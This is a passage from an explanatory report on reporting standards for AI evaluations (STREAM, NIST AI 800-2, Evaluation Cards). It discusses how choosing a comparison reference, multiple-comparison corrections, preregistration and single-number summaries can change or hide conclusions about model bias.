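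*STREAM* calls for a comparison group more clearly than other recent standards for reporting AI tests. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts, for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities that could help someone build a weapon. Under *STREAM*, a report that uses a human baseline should describe who the people were, how the testers recruited them, how they performed and how their test differed from the model's. A report without one should explain why and offer another point of comparison. *STREAM* also calls for measures of uncertainty, results under alternative testing conditions, and the findings that would have refuted the conclusion. Its checklist doesn't cover whether the conclusion would hold with a different baseline, though "alternative testing conditions" could easily include one.

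Government guidance is more permissive. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the shared advice of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It says that evaluators "should consider" human or AI baselines, depending on the purpose, that baselines should be statistically robust, and that every model should be scored with the same criteria and graders. But the advice mostly concerns what models can do. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test the way models tend to behave, and most measures of bias and opinion are tests of behavior.

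In January 2026 the US agency NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, for comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its three parts, the last of which is on analysing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), that part covers statistical uncertainty, data sharing and the need to qualify claims, and it recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals. Item-level results would help readers calculate a paired margin of error, which they can't do from totals alone. A separate NIST project is developing templates for public AI documentation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that comments on the first draft closed in September 2026.

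Current practice falls well short of these standards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, built a reporting framework from them, and applied it to about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. For the median benchmark, the published information filled only 10.7% of the framework's fields. Scores were almost always reported, but comparison context was among the fields that were "systematically absent". Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

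The framework has a place for baselines, and its software flags scores that are hard to compare because they come from different settings or different reporters. It would flag scores from two laboratories that ran a model at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random its answers are), but not the two one-line reports about group A, which used the same scores and differed only in the reference.

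### Irrelevant references, selective reporting and the single number

Some references are irrelevant, and reporting them often only creates doubt about a sound result. For example, if the question is whether group A gets worse service than the best-served group, comparing A with the worst-served group doesn't help answer it. Steegen et al. agree that variation across the other options is uninformative when one option is clearly the most appropriate, but they also want every plausible option included. The sensible rule is to exclude a reference because it doesn't answer the question, and to write down the reason before seeing the scores. An evaluator who decides a reference is irrelevant only after it has reversed the result should report the reversal and let readers judge the reason for excluding it.

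A more serious problem is that computing many comparisons gives people more results to choose from and produces more false alarms. If all six gaps in the two-model example were really zero and the tests were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. A standard correction for six tests widens the margin from ±0.009 to ±0.012, which makes model 2's leads of 0.01 over C and D inconclusive. Model 1's three gaps remain significant.

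The correction is necessary when someone searches the six gaps for a significant one, but not when they planned in advance to claim that A leads under every reference. That claim has to pass every test. If any of the leads is really zero, the chance of passing all the tests is no higher than the chance of passing the test for that lead, so each test can use the uncorrected threshold.

Fixing the main reference in advance stops an evaluator from choosing it to suit the result, but it doesn't show whether the result is fragile. As Steegen et al. point out about preregistration in general, a decision can be arbitrary even if the researcher made it early. Publishing the whole grid shows the fragility but doesn't settle which cell answers the question, so an evaluator should do both. At present, almost nobody publicly fixes the reference in advance. In the results that Reuel and colleagues collected,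 the field for a link to a preregistration was always empty.

Finally, readers with little time want one number. The policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed asked for clear takeaways, and the resulting software opens with a plain-language summary and puts the technical detail in a research view of the same records. Results that depend on a comparison group can reasonably be reported the same way, provided the summary names the group.

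Averaging over the references to get a single number amounts to choosing a fourth reference, so it isn't neutral. Because gaps add up, A's average lead over B, C and D equals its lead over their average, shown in the last row of the example's table. Relative to that average, model 2 favours A by 0.01 more than model 1 does, and the reversal with D is hidden. It is better to keep the main reference and print the range beside it: "Relative to B, model 2 favours A by 0.03 more than model 1 does (−0.03 to +0.03 across references)." This still fits on one line and lets readers see that the sign depends on the reference.
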